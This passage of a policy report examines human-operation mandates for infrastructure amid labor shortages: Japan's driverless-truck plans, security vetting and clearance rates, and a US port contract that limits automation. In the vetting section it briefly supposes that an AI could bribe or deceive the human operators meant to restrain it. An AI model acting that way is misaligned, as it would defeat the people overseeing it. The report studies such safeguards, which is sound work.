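Acemoglu and Restrepo studied firms that were free to choose between workers and machines. A manufacturer that keeps expensive welders may lose customers to a rival that uses robots. The owner of a regulated power grid often has no rival and may be able to raise prices to cover higher wages, so it is under less pressure to automate.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's mechanism depends on older people being less suited to manual production, but a control-room operator of 58 needs judgement and alertness more than strength. An older workforce therefore need not mean a shortage of operators until they retire. Dock workers, track crews and the people who repair power lines fit the model better. Acemoglu and Restrepo list utilities among the industries that rely most on middle-aged workers, based on American data from 1990, so ageing could affect a power company's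 maintenance depots before its control rooms.

They also found that ageing had no effect on computer imports and no positive link with computer patents. Software that could run a power station or dispatch trains may have more in common with computers than with welding robots. The evidence that ageing speeds up the spread of robots is fairly good, but extending it to AI would be a guess.

AI could also make automation profitable without ageing, by lowering P. In the welding example, if better software cut the robot's cost from $32 to $10 an hour, the firm would replace a welder paid $30 an hour even in a young country. A mandate to keep her would cost the firm $20 for every hour she worked. If ageing then raised her wage to $35, the mandate would cost $25 an hour, and four-fifths of that would be due to the cheaper robot.

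## State programmes to automate factories and road freight

Factory owners who run short of welders can buy robots without asking the government, but haulage firms that run short of drivers can't switch to driverless trucks until the state changes the law. Traffic law has traditionally required a person at the wheel. Japan has changed its law, and its ministries have published their reasons in detail, citing both an ageing workforce and competition with American and Chinese companies.

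### Japan's "2024 problem"

Since April 2024, Japanese truck drivers may work at most 960 hours of overtime a year. They were previously exempt from the general legal limit on overtime. New rules also cut the normal maximum working day for drivers, including breaks, from 16 hours to 15. The purpose, according to ABC News' *Japan plans automated cargo transport system to relieve shortage of drivers*, is to prevent overwork and accidents and make the job tolerable. Officials expected a loss of transport capacity, which became known as the "2024 problem".

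According to a seminar record from JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute, road freight capacity would fall by 14% in fiscal 2024 and by 34% by fiscal 2030 if nobody responded to the new limits on drivers' hours. Ageing could hardly have caused the first 14 points so quickly, so the state created roughly two-fifths of the predicted shortfall by improving drivers' working conditions. Most of the rest depends on older drivers retiring and too few young people replacing them.

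The forecast was a warning about what would happen without countermeasures, and freight did not break down in 2024. News On Japan's *Isuzu Begins Full Development of Second-Generation AI Truck*, from September 2026, gives a lower projection, in which Japan would be unable to move up to 25% of its current freight in 2030. The number of drivers has stayed flat, according to The Star's *Japan relies on foreign workers to secure its transportation capacity*, but 47% of them were 50 or older in 2025 and only 11% were under 30. Japan is preparing for a loss of drivers that has mostly not happened yet, much as the firms studied by Acemoglu and Restrepo seemed to buy robots based on the workforce they expected to have.

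Low pay also contributes to the driver shortage. JTTRI reports that drivers work about 20% longer than the average employee and earn about 10% less, and that there are two vacancies for every applicant. Better pay would presumably attract some people to the job, even in a shrinking population.

### What the law requires of a person

Engineers grade automated driving by how much the vehicle does alone. At Level 2, the vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, the vehicle drives itself within set conditions, such as on a particular motorway, and brings itself to safety if those conditions no longer hold. Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in 2022 to allow Level 4 services from April 2023.

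| Measure | Person required before | Person required after |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 permits, 2023 | A driver in the vehicle | A named supervisor, in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring site |
| Overtime cap, 2024 | A driver, with no legal cap on overtime | A driver, for at most 960 hours of overtime a year |
| T2's present truck service (Level 2) | A driver | A driver |
| T2's planned service (Level 4), fiscal 2027 | A driver for the whole route | A supervisor on the motorway and a driver on ordinary roads |
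| Automated cargo road, mid-2030s | A driver in each truck carrying the goods | No driver in the planned corridor |
| Mobility Roadmap 2026 | A supervisor at Level 4 | The same, but watching many more vehicles |
| Cabinet's reform plan, July 2026 | A driver at Level 2, a supervisor at Level 4 | The same |

The 2023 amendment is the only measure in the table that removed a legal duty to have a driver, and it requires a supervisor instead. The Digital Agency's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), or Mobility Roadmap 2026, counts 12 permits for such driverless operations by May 2026. Most Japanese projects are still short trials or cover small areas.

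The number of jobs the rule protects depends on how many vehicles each supervisor may watch. The roadmap says that automated driving will relieve the labor shortage only if one person monitors several vehicles, and eventually tens of them. If each supervisor watched 30 trucks, a fleet of 2,000 would need 67 supervisors on duty instead of 2,000 drivers. The rule would then protect few jobs, even though it would still require human supervisors.

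Remote supervision would probably not make freight depend much on people, because a Level 4 truck drives itself whether or not the supervisor is paying attention. Supervisors matter more when a truck gets stuck, and the National Police Agency has been working out when a remote worker may give a stalled vehicle information or advice. In the 13 districts the government has chosen for early services, people still often have to take over in station forecourts, at right turns, and around parked cars and bicycles. Freight would need supervisors' help for as long as such failures remained common.

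### T2's trucks between Tokyo and Osaka

T2, which Mitsui and the AI developer Preferred Networks founded in 2022, is further along with self-driving trucks than most Japanese firms. It develops the driving system and carries freight for paying customers. In July 2025 it began Japan's first commercial service with Level 2 trucks, between the Kanto region around Tokyo and the Kansai region around Osaka, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Accelerates Self-Driving Truck Tests, Aiming for "Level 4"* (2025).

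T2's chief executive, Masatomo Kumabe, described the service to a government working group in March 2026. It was making three runs each weekday for nine companies, according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Mobility Working Group (15th)* (2026). The firm plans to begin Level 4 service in fiscal 2027 and to have about 2,000 trucks by 2032. A driver will take each truck to a switching point near the motorway and get out, and another driver will board at the far end. KDDI, a telecoms company, is to monitor the trucks remotely, and an insurer is to send people to the scene when something goes wrong.

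Limits on working hours protect truck drivers from overwork, but they also give employers a stronger reason to replace them with driverless trucks. According to T2's press release *国内初 「関東ー関西間の1日1往復」を実証 物流事業者7社が協力* (2026), the 15-hour limit allows only a one-way trip between Kanto and Kansai each day. A driverless truck could also make the return trip, which T2 expects would at least double the truck's capacity. In January 2026, T2 and seven logistics firms tested this schedule by completing two round trips within 48 hours.

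In March 2026 a T2 truck drove about 500 kilometres between the regions without manual intervention, though still at Level 2. T2 has also been testing on ordinary roads since mid-September. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nhật Bản thử nghiệm xe tải tự lái trên đường bộ*, a Vietnamese report, describes a run of about 600 metres that ended with the truck merging onto a motorway. T2 says the difficulty now is keeping the truck safe when the weather suddenly worsens or equipment fails.

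Isuzu also aims for Level 4 automated driving in fiscal 2027. When the delivery company Yamato tested a semi-trailer with Mitsubishi Fuso and TIER IV in February 2026, the automated system drove only about 100 of the route's 500 kilometres, according to Logistics Manager's *Autonomous trucking trial completed in Japan*. A senior official at one truck maker told Jiji Press that a single accident could turn the public against the technology.

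Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) subsidises self-driving trucks through a ¥1.275 billion support scheme, *自動運転トラック実装支援事業*. The scheme covers up to half the cost of vehicles, depots, monitoring systems and the first year's operation. A company can claim up to ¥50 million for each of two trucks. According to the call for applicants, MLIT also subsidises the wages of drivers on board Level 2 trucks.

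Permits are another obstacle. A bus usually stays within one prefecture, but a truck going from Tokyo to Osaka crosses several. Toshinori Nemoto, a logistics specialist at Keiai University, told the working group that operators have to apply to the public safety commission in each prefecture and to each regional transport bureau. He thought the government should reconsider this requirement. Repealing a rule that requires a driver may achieve little for years if the permit procedure that replaces it is slow.

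### A cargo road without drivers

Japan also plans an "auto flow road", a freight corridor between Tokyo and Osaka that would carry wheeled boxes instead of trucks. The boxes, each 180 centimetres high and 110 centimetres wide and long, would run around the clock without crews, in dedicated space along motorways or underground. Machines would do the loading. ABC News reports that trials should start in 2027 or early 2028, with full operation by the mid-2030s. People may still have to deliver goods from the corridor to customers' doors.

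The ministry gives three reasons for the project: the shrinking labor force, drivers' workloads and carbon emissions. It had not set a budget when ABC News reported on the plan. More than 100 companies have since joined a council to develop the project. Because engineers would design the corridor for unmanned use from the start, the government would not have to take away any driver's existing job. A state that wanted to keep people in freight would have to write a new mandate for the corridor before it opened, because keeping the old truck rules would not be enough.

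### The roadmap and the Cabinet's reform plan

On 21 July 2026 the government adopted the Mobility Roadmap and a broad programme of regulatory reform. The roadmap repeats a target of 10,000 automated service vehicles by fiscal 2030, counting buses and taxis as well as trucks. A separate target is for Japanese manufacturers to win about 25% of worldwide sales of automated vehicles in the 2030s, which matches their present share of the car market.

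Japan's Digital Agency gives separate social and industrial reasons for automated driving. The social ones are the shortage of bus, taxi and truck drivers, the closure of rural routes, and road accidents. The industrial ones include the size of the car industry, which has annual shipments and related revenue of about ¥72 trillion, provides about 8% of Japan's jobs and makes up 16% of its exports. The agency warns that if foreign companies controlled automated driving, Japan could face cyberattacks, lose important data abroad and become less secure economically.

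An earlier proposal, the Digital Agency's *2040デジタル・モビリティ国家を自動運転で実現する提言* (2026), also aimed both to cope with population decline and to strengthen the industry. It called for automated public transport that costs less per kilometre than services with human drivers. According to the roadmap, automated driving still costs more than manual driving, and many of the 13 districts depend on subsidies. Without state support, most operators would have little reason to switch yet.

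The Cabinet Office's *規制改革実施計画* (2026), the reform programme, opens with population decline and puts automated driving in a chapter on regional revitalisation and labor shortages. Its measures are modest:

- The police are to share examples of how they interpret traffic rules, so that developers know what a vehicle may do, for instance when parked cars block the left lane.
- The transport ministry is to certify good "Level 2++" vehicles, which use AI to drive on ordinary roads but still need a driver to watch.
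- The ministry is also to decide how the Japan Transport Safety Board should investigate accidents involving automated vehicles.

None of these removes a person whom the law now requires. The Cabinet Office's *規制改革実施計画（令和８年７月21日閣議決定）概要（主な事項）* (2026), a summary of the programme, includes a related measure that would clarify the rules for testing walking robots on pavements, but that measure does not remove a required person either.

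A government can also deal with a shortage by letting less qualified people do the work. Hamamoto (2026), in *Regulatory Reform 2026 x Mobility, Logistics and Transport*, a consultant's guide to the programme, reports that a shortage of mechanics led Japan's government to confirm that drivers in its ride-sharing scheme may carry out the three-monthly vehicle checks themselves. The law still requires a person to do the checks, but many more people are now eligible.

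### Recruiting drivers abroad

Recruiting drivers from abroad is the main alternative to driverless trucks. Japan opened road transport to foreign workers in 2024 under its Specified Skilled Worker programme, which admits people with tested skills to occupations that are short of labor. The government initially allowed for up to 24,500 foreign drivers over five years, including bus and taxi drivers.

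Yamato plans to hire up to 500 Vietnamese drivers over five years from 2027, according to The Star. SBS, another logistics group, wants about 1,800 foreign drivers within ten years, or roughly 30% of its total. Three Vietnamese recruits who arrived at a Yamato subsidiary at the end of January were due to start work by the end of 2026, after getting Japanese licences and learning the traffic rules. The subsidiary isn't short of drivers yet, but its managing director expects its capacity to shrink unless it hires abroad.

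These plans are comparable in size to T2's. If each of T2's 2,000 trucks did the daily work of two drivers, the fleet would do the work of about 4,000 drivers in 2032, before allowing for days off. Yamato and SBS together hope to recruit 2,300. Both figures are far below the number of retirements ahead. Japan has roughly 850,000 truck drivers, of whom about 400,000 are 50 or older and will reach 65 within fifteen years. Even if all 24,500 foreign workers drove trucks, they would replace only about 6% of that group.

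Foreign drivers can already work on any road in Japan, while the first driverless trucks will be confined to motorways. Haulage firms will probably use both. The more foreign drivers they recruited, the easier it would be for Japan to keep a rule requiring a person at the wheel, at least until driverless trucks became much cheaper.

### Robots and humanoids in China, South Korea and Japan

Automating factories requires no comparable change in the law, so governments have mostly offered funding and set targets for it. Population features more prominently in some of their plans than in others.

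China's industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots in 2023. They called for mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027, and described humanoids as a new high ground in technological competition. An earlier programme, "Robot+", aimed to double manufacturing's robot density from its 2020 level by 2025. In March 2025 the government announced a fund that it expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan over twenty years for AI, robotics and other advanced technologies. Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial strategy, mentioned rising labor costs as one of several pressures on manufacturers. Demography is more prominent in China's programmes for elder-care robots.

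South Korea gives more weight to its shrinking workforce. Under its robot plan from early 2024, it aims to have a million robots in use by 2030, partly to make up for a shortage of workers. The plan involves more than 3 trillion won of public and private investment. The K-Humanoid Alliance, which the industry ministry launched with companies and universities in April 2025, is mainly about competition. It expects more than 1 trillion won of investment by 2030 and wants South Korea to be a world leader in humanoids by then. Its members plan to develop a shared AI model for robots by 2028, along with a humanoid that weighs under 60 kilograms and can lift 20 kilograms.

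Japan made the demographic argument earlier, in its New Robot Strategy of 2015, which presented robots as an answer to low birth rates, ageing and labor shortages and planned ¥100 billion of public and private investment over five years. The emphasis has since moved towards keeping up in AI. The economy ministry's budget for fiscal 2026 set aside ¥387.3 billion for domestic AI models, data infrastructure and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. That is about 300 times the transport ministry's support for driverless trucks, although much of the ¥387.3 billion has little to do with factories.

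Even highly automated factories keep some people. In 2012, John Markoff of the *New York Times* visited Philips' shaver factory in Drachten, the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms worked three shifts a day, every day of the year. Several dozen people worked each shift, about a tenth as many as at the company's plant in Zhuhai, China. They mostly supervised the robots and checked the product. Xiaomi says its phone factory in Beijing can run around the clock with the lights off, but engineers still have to maintain the equipment. A mandate to keep people in such factories would have to protect maintenance and repair work, because production no longer requires workers on the assembly line.

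### Driverless trucks in Germany

Germany changed its law before Japan did. A 2017 law had required a driver ready to take over, but since July 2021 Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles without one in approved areas of the public road network. The owner must provide a "technical supervisor", who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. A 2022 ordinance required this supervisor to have an engineering or technician's qualification as well as a driving licence. Fewer people are therefore eligible to supervise than to drive, though one supervisor may be able to oversee several vehicles.

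Five years later, driverless freight is still mostly at the trial stage. A manufacturer needs federal approval for the vehicle, and the owner needs a state authority's approval for each operating area. EU rules from 2022 also limited manufacturers to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. More fundamentally, truck makers don't yet mass-produce a suitable vehicle. MAN drove a prototype on a motorway in 2024 with a safety driver on board and expects series production around 2030.

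German haulage associations complain of a severe driver shortage, but customers can already hire trucks and crews from elsewhere in Europe. Foreign-registered trucks drive roughly two-fifths of the tolled truck kilometres in Germany, which makes the shortage less urgent than in Japan. The transport ministry promoted the 2021 law mainly as a way to make Germany the first country to bring driverless vehicles from research into everyday use.

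### How much of the push is demographic

Demography probably explains most of Japan's interest in rural buses and the cargo road. It also explains why the freight programme concentrates on long motorway routes, which use the most driver hours. But Japan's target for world sales makes sense only as industrial policy, since a country that only needed to replace drivers could buy the technology from abroad. The Digital Agency's *モビリティ･ロードマップ2026の概要* (2026), a summary of the roadmap, lists the technology gap with the United States and China among the reasons for acting.

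Companies short of drivers may care less about where the technology comes from. T2 has agreed to license a driving system from the American company PlusAI rather than rely only on its own, according to Business News This Week's *PlusAI and T2 Partner on Autonomous Trucks in Japan*. That might help relieve the driver shortage, but it does little for the technological independence that the roadmap calls for.

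Competition is clearly the main motive for China's humanoid programme. South Korea cites both competition and workforce concerns, giving more weight to the workforce in its general robot plan and to competition in its humanoid alliance. Stated reasons are weak evidence of actual motives, though, because a ministry asking for money has an incentive to mention every problem its programme might solve.

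The United States is a better test because its working-age population is still growing. In April 2025 the American company Aurora started a driverless truck service between Dallas and Houston, which the Digital Agency calls the world's first commercial Level 4 truck service on public roads. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat, although Texas law did not require one. A country can therefore develop driverless trucks while its workforce is growing, and companies may keep a person on board even when the law does not make them.

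Because the motives are mixed, addressing only one may not be enough to keep a human-operation mandate in place. More immigration would weaken the demographic case for repealing it, but would not remove the fear of falling behind China or the United States. An international agreement to keep people in certain jobs might reduce that fear, but Japan would still need to find enough drivers.

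## What counts as a labor shortage, and how citizenship and security rules create one

Japan would probably be short of fewer truck drivers if the job paid better and had shorter hours. Whether a shortage threatens a rule that requires human operators depends on its cause, because some shortages can be fixed more cheaply than by replacing people with machines.

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines an occupational shortage as a lasting gap between the number of workers employers want and the number willing to work at the current wage and conditions in a particular place. The gap can have four causes, and several often operate together.

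| Cause | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Wages and vacancies rise in many occupations at once, and few people are unemployed | Immigration, later retirement, automation |
| Pay or conditions too poor | Vacancies last for years while wages barely rise, and qualified people work elsewhere | Better pay, shorter hours |
| Training too slow | Many applicants for each training place, high failure rates, long delays before trainees qualify | More instructors and places, earlier recruitment |
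| Eligibility too narrow | Employers turn away capable applicants because of nationality, criminal record, age or health, or wait months for clearance | Looser rules, faster checks |

A remedy does little to relieve a labor shortage if it addresses the wrong cause. If a grid company already has ten applicants for each training place, higher pay will bring it more applicants but no more controllers. Adding training places will lengthen the queue for security clearance if recruits are already waiting for it.

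Ageing directly reduces the number of available workers, and it can also make the other problems worse. For example, a training school built to replace 100 operators a year will fall behind when 150 retire each year.

### Why economists doubt that shortages exist

Many economists would say that an employer with a shortage is unwilling to pay the market wage. Deloitte's *Where's the labor shortage?* argues that there is no general shortage as long as overall wages are stagnant. Higher pay in some occupations leads people to change jobs, however painful employers find it. *Fears Economy Wide Labor Shortages Are Completely Groundless*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, makes the stronger claim that an economy-wide shortage is impossible because what workers produce must equal what they consume, although single occupations can run short. This argument leaves out retired people, who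 consume without producing, so it is less convincing for an ageing country.

The objection that higher wages would solve the shortage is strong when a mandate for human operators covers few posts. Paying 5,000 operators an extra $100,000 a year each would cost $500 million, which a large country could afford. Demographic decline would then make the mandate more expensive but not unworkable.

An employer may still find it rational to leave posts empty. Suppose a company pays 1,000 controllers $100,000 a year each and needs 100 more, but can only attract them with $120,000. If it has to pay everyone the same, the new controllers cost $12 million a year and the raise for the existing ones costs another $20 million, so each additional controller costs $320,000 a year. An economist will attribute the vacancies to the company's unwillingness to pay this much, even if its managers call them a shortage.

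Higher pay also works slowly when training takes years, as it does for reactor operators and air traffic controllers. Until the first trainees qualify, a raise mostly moves licensed people from one employer to another. Employers also may not be free to raise pay, because governments fix pay scales for public employees and a regulated grid company may need permission to recover higher wages from its customers. A state that wanted to keep requiring human operators could change those pay rules, so they are a weaker obstacle than training time.

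Employers can raise pay to attract eligible people from other jobs, but only until the eligible pool runs out, because higher pay doesn't qualify applicants who are excluded by their nationality or a criminal conviction.

### Who may hold a critical post

Citizenship matters most for access to state secrets. The United States grants full security clearances only to its citizens, but it is less strict about who may operate infrastructure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners of nuclear plants to check the identity, immigration status, criminal record, credit history and psychological fitness of anyone who enters the protected parts of a site without an escort, and to test them for drugs and alcohol. It does not require these people to be citizens.

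American port workers need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential to enter secure areas without an escort. According to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, officials take fingerprints and proof of identity and citizenship, then search terrorism, immigration and criminal databases. They keep monitoring cardholders while the card is valid, generally for five years. Permanent residents can also qualify. About 2.3 million people held the card in December 2025, so it is unlikely to cause a national shortage of dockworkers.

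The card can still keep out willing workers. *TWIC Efficiency Act* (2026), a brief from the Center for Employment Opportunities, which helps people find work after prison, objects that anyone who applies within a year of release automatically receives a preliminary refusal, whatever their offence.

Britain relies more on length of residence. Applicants normally need about three years in the country for a Counter Terrorist Check, five for Security Check clearance and ten for Developed Vetting, the most intrusive level. People who work at nuclear sites need the appropriate clearance before they start, according to Security Cleared Jobs' *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?* An engineer who moves to Britain at 25 might be 35 before she can hold the most sensitive posts.

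Germany checks the reliability of people who work at nuclear sites. Its last reactors closed in 2023, but the checks still matter for dismantling and waste storage. A separate law requires vetting for sensitive posts in other vital facilities to prevent sabotage. Neither check generally requires German citizenship. South Korean public agencies may employ foreigners, except in posts that involve national security or secrets.

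Upper age limits are rare outside aviation. Medical requirements are more common, and reactor operators are among those who have to meet them.

The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities, which are organisations that provide essential services such as energy and transport, could extend background checks to many more infrastructure jobs. Each member state decides when an organisation may request a check, and the organisation must justify it. Checks may cover people in sensitive roles, people with physical or remote access to premises or control systems, and applicants for such jobs. Organisations must also consider contractors' staff when deciding which personnel perform critical functions. A technician who controls a substation remotely could therefore face the same check as someone working on site.

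At a minimum, the check confirms a person's identity and looks for criminal offences relevant to the post. The directive does not require EU citizenship. Member states must answer one another's requests for criminal records within ten working days, but this deadline does not bind countries outside the EU, so checks on immigrants from those countries may take longer. According to *CER Directive 2026* (Poola, 2026), a blog post from an identity-checking company, governments had until 17 July 2026 to designate critical entities, which then have ten months to introduce the security measures. The measures' effect on recruitment will not be visible until 2027 or later.

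Japan's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024) requires officials and contractors' employees to have clearance to handle designated information about critical infrastructure and supply chains, such as details of weaknesses in a power grid. With the applicant's consent, investigators look into criminal and disciplinary records, drug use, mental disorders, drinking, debts and any links to sabotage or spying. They also ask for the present and former nationalities of the applicant's spouse, parents, children, siblings and parents-in-law. Clearance lasts up to ten years.

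The Act governs access to designated information, not to control rooms, so an operator who never sees such information doesn't need this clearance. A mandate to limit AI would presumably need to require vetting based on what people can switch on or off, as the EU directive allows, as well as on what they may read.

### How long clearance takes and how often applicants fail

American contractors wait an average of 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 days for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site reporting official figures from 2026. Officials spend 97 of the 243 days investigating the applicant and 126 deciding whether to grant the clearance.

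Official progress reports are more favourable. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that high-risk investigations, which include those for Top Secret, take 60 days, down from 157. But this figure covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later. American data on waiting times are also unreliable in general. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more.

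British waiting times show how quickly a vetting service can deteriorate and recover. In April 2022 the government completed 7% of Developed Vetting cases within its 95-day limit, against a target of 85%, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). By November the share had risen to 54%. In Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025), a record of written questions, a minister says the service has met its agreed targets since April 2024.

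Japan's new security clearance system has started slowly. Associated Press of Pakistan's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes* reported that officials expected several thousand people to go through it in the first fiscal year. According to the Cabinet Office, the government completed 18 assessments between May and December 2025, none of them for contractors' staff, and had not approved any contractors. Ministries had requested 217 investigations. They were under little pressure to hurry, because until May 2026 they could let chosen people handle the information without clearance.

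Published refusal rates are very low. All 18 Japanese applicants passed. Under Japan's older law on state secrets, the government assessed 64,939 people in 2025 and cleared all but five, or about one in 13,000, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. Another 22 refused to take part. Britain doesn't publish comparable figures, and in March 2025 its information regulator, the ICO, upheld the government's refusal to release them (*Decision notice*, 2025).

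*Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a guide by Ashley Jones from the job board ClearedJobs.Net, found no current national denial rate for the United States. The closest substitute is the Defense Department's total for fiscal 2021, when it denied or revoked clearances in 1,810 of 836,461 cases, or 0.2%. Those cases include other kinds of checks, so the rate for new applicants could be higher. In fiscal 2015, the CIA refused clearances to 8.5% of its applicants and the FBI to 0.1%. Part of the difference is that the FBI could drop unsuitable candidates before they counted as refusals.

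The only available figures for port workers are from the credential's first months. Marine Link's *DHS* (2008) reports that 120,148 people had enrolled by February 2008 and 2,033 of them (1.7%) had received initial disqualification letters. Officials had granted 705 of 952 appeals, so many of the initial disqualifications were mistaken or rested on incomplete records.

These rates understate how many people the rules exclude. Foreigners barred by nationality are not counted in the American clearance figures, and people with serious convictions or large debts might not apply. Employers also have little reason to nominate someone likely to fail.

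### From 40 million workers to 6,900

This example uses invented shares to show how these rules narrow a national workforce. A country has 40 million workers, 10% of them foreign. It needs five people per post to staff 1,300 grid-control posts around the clock, or 6,500 operators. By 2050, 9 million foreign workers have replaced 9 million citizens who left the workforce. The example assumes foreigners are as likely as citizens to hold a licence.

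| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left today | People left in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the workforce | – | 40,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Licensed | 1 in 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Citizen | 90% today, 67.5% in 2050 | 9,000 | 6,750 |
| Within age limits | 85% | 7,650 | 5,738 |
| Medically fit | 95% | 7,268 | 5,451 |
| Cleared | 95% | 6,904 | 5,178 |

The country has about 400 operators to spare today. In 2050 it is 1,300 short, even though immigration has kept its workforce from shrinking. A government that looked only at the size of the workforce would miss the shortage.

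The licence requirement excludes far more people than any other, so training more citizens is the most direct remedy. At 2050 rates, about 77% of newly licensed citizens would meet the remaining requirements. To close the gap, the country would need to license roughly 1,720 more citizens out of a citizen workforce of 27 million. This small number gives some support to the wage objection even in this case, provided the government starts training people early enough.

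### Why strict vetting conflicts with immigration

If a rule requires human operators in order to limit AI, those operators would need careful vetting, because the rule protects people only if they are trustworthy. Cotra warns that a small group of defectors might be enough to defeat it. Immigration is the main way to enlarge a shrinking workforce quickly, but immigrants' records are harder to check, and their nationality may exclude them.

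Ordinary clearance rules may not be a good guide to who would resist an AI. They are largely designed to find people who might help a foreign government, and a citizen is not obviously harder for an AI to bribe or deceive than a foreigner. The financial checks would still be useful, since someone with large debts is easier to bribe, whoever offers the money. Jones reports that 378 of 486 denials to defense contractors' staff in 2017 cited financial problems, while only 33 cited foreign influence. A government would probably still keep the nationality rules, because a rival state might want to sabotage the same control rooms.

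Immigrants can also help without holding the restricted posts. If foreign workers drive trucks and staff hospitals, employers in those fields compete less for the citizens a grid company wants to train. This helps only if control-room work pays enough to attract those citizens.

Governments have at least three ways to ease the conflict directly. One is to accept people whom an ally has already cleared. *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that Japan introduced its 2024 law partly to bring its information security into line with that of Western countries. The law lets ministries share designated information with governments that protect it equally well. However, sharing information with Germany doesn't entitle a German engineer to run a Japanese substation. Germany and South Korea will also be short of workers, and Japanese haulage firms recruit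 in countries such as Vietnam, which are outside this group of allies.

Faster vetting would help employers, but much of the gain would come only once. A company that hires 1,000 people a year and waits 243 days for each clearance has about 670 recruits waiting at any time. Halving the wait would put about 330 of them to work sooner, but annual hiring would rise only if fewer candidates gave up while waiting. Shorter waits are possible at lower levels of clearance. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), reports 19 days for the basic level and 53 for the next one up in 2025–26.

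In the United States, about 80% of workers undergoing vetting can already start after a preliminary decision, before vetting ends, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies supplied data. Some people who start early may later be denied clearance, a risk that would matter more at a human chokepoint. Of the 486 contractors' employees in the 2017 denial figures, 165 had received interim clearance. In 151 of those cases, the full investigation found problems that the applicant had not disclosed.

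Opening posts to permanent residents would enlarge the pool more. If half the foreign workers in the example had permanent residence by 2050 and met the other requirements at the same rate as citizens, the eligible pool would grow by about 1,250 people, and the shortfall would drop from about 1,300 operators to 75. American ports already accept permanent residents, and investigators can check their records from the years they have lived in the country. But Japan normally grants permanent residence only after ten years, so foreign workers who arrive in 2027 could not fill such posts until about 2037.

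## Container ports and union contracts that limit automation

A union contract requires ports on the US East and Gulf coasts to employ dockworkers. The contract is between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which is the dockworkers' union, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. It expires on 30 September 2030. No federal law requires ports to employ dockworkers, although dockworkers need a federal credential to enter a port without an escort.

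### How a container terminal works

When a ship berths, workers called lashers remove the rods and locks that hold its containers in place. A ship-to-shore crane on the quay lifts each container off, and a vehicle carries it to the yard. Another crane stacks it there, and it stays until a truck or train collects it. Trucks enter and leave through a gate, where a clerk or a camera records the truck and the container. Exports go through the same steps in reverse.

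| Step | Conventional terminal | Semi-automated terminal | Fully automated terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lashing | By hand | By hand | By hand |
| Quay crane | Operator in the cab | Operator, usually in the cab | Operator in the cab or at a remote desk |
| Quay to yard | Driver | Driver | Driverless vehicle |
| Stacking | Operator in the cab | Automatic crane, with remote help | Automatic crane, with remote help |
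| Gate | Clerk | Cameras and radio tags, clerk for problems | Cameras and radio tags, clerk for problems |
| Repairs | Mechanics | Mechanics and technicians | Mechanics and technicians |

The names in the table follow *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2023), which defines a terminal as fully automated if machines handle both the yard stacks and the trip from the quay. People still lash the containers in such a terminal. Remote operators often guide a container through the last few inches onto a truck, and they take over when something unexpected happens.

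Knatz and her co-authors counted 62 automated container terminals in operation in early 2022, out of about 1,300 worldwide, and most of the 62 were only semi-automated. According to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, reported that year that no terminal anywhere had completely automated its quay cranes.

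### The East and Gulf Coast contract

Article XI of the United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". Read literally, the ban on terminals covers no terminal that exists today, but the ban on equipment rules out the driverless yard vehicles that some West Coast terminals use. Another clause bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which keeps crane operators on the quay.

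The rules for yard cranes are looser. Employers may install new remotely operated cranes, but an ILA member must control the vertical and horizontal movement when the crane serves a ship or a truck. A terminal handling ships and trucks at the same time needs at least one operator for each new crane. When it is handling only ships, local negotiators set the number of operators, subject to approval by both national parties. Rail-mounted cranes already in use keep their existing staffing.

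The union can't veto other new technology indefinitely. An employer has to give notice and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If those talks fail, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides.

The staffing rule for yard cranes is probably cheap at present. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116, and that remote control lets employers assign several cranes to one worker. If one operator could otherwise handle four cranes, the 36 new cranes would need nine operators on duty, but the contract requires 36 when the terminal is serving ships and trucks together. At the top basic wage of $54 an hour, which took effect this month, filling the 27 extra positions for 16 hours a day on 300 days would cost about $7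 million a year before overtime and benefits. That is about $2 for each of the roughly 3.5 million twenty-foot container units (TEU) the port handles annually.

A terminal that ignored the rule would save about $23,000 a day in this example. The contract's penalty for introducing technology in violation of Article XI is $10,000 a day, too little to deter it. The stronger sanction is the union's right to withhold labor from an operator that refuses to acknowledge a violation.

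The contract does more to protect operators' jobs than to keep ports dependent on operators. One of its appendices recommends cameras, positioning sensors, anti-sway controls and obstacle detection, so that operators can place containers two inches apart. A crane with all this equipment might need little more than different software to work alone. The contract would then still require an operator, but the port would no longer depend on one to move containers.

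### What it took to renew the ban

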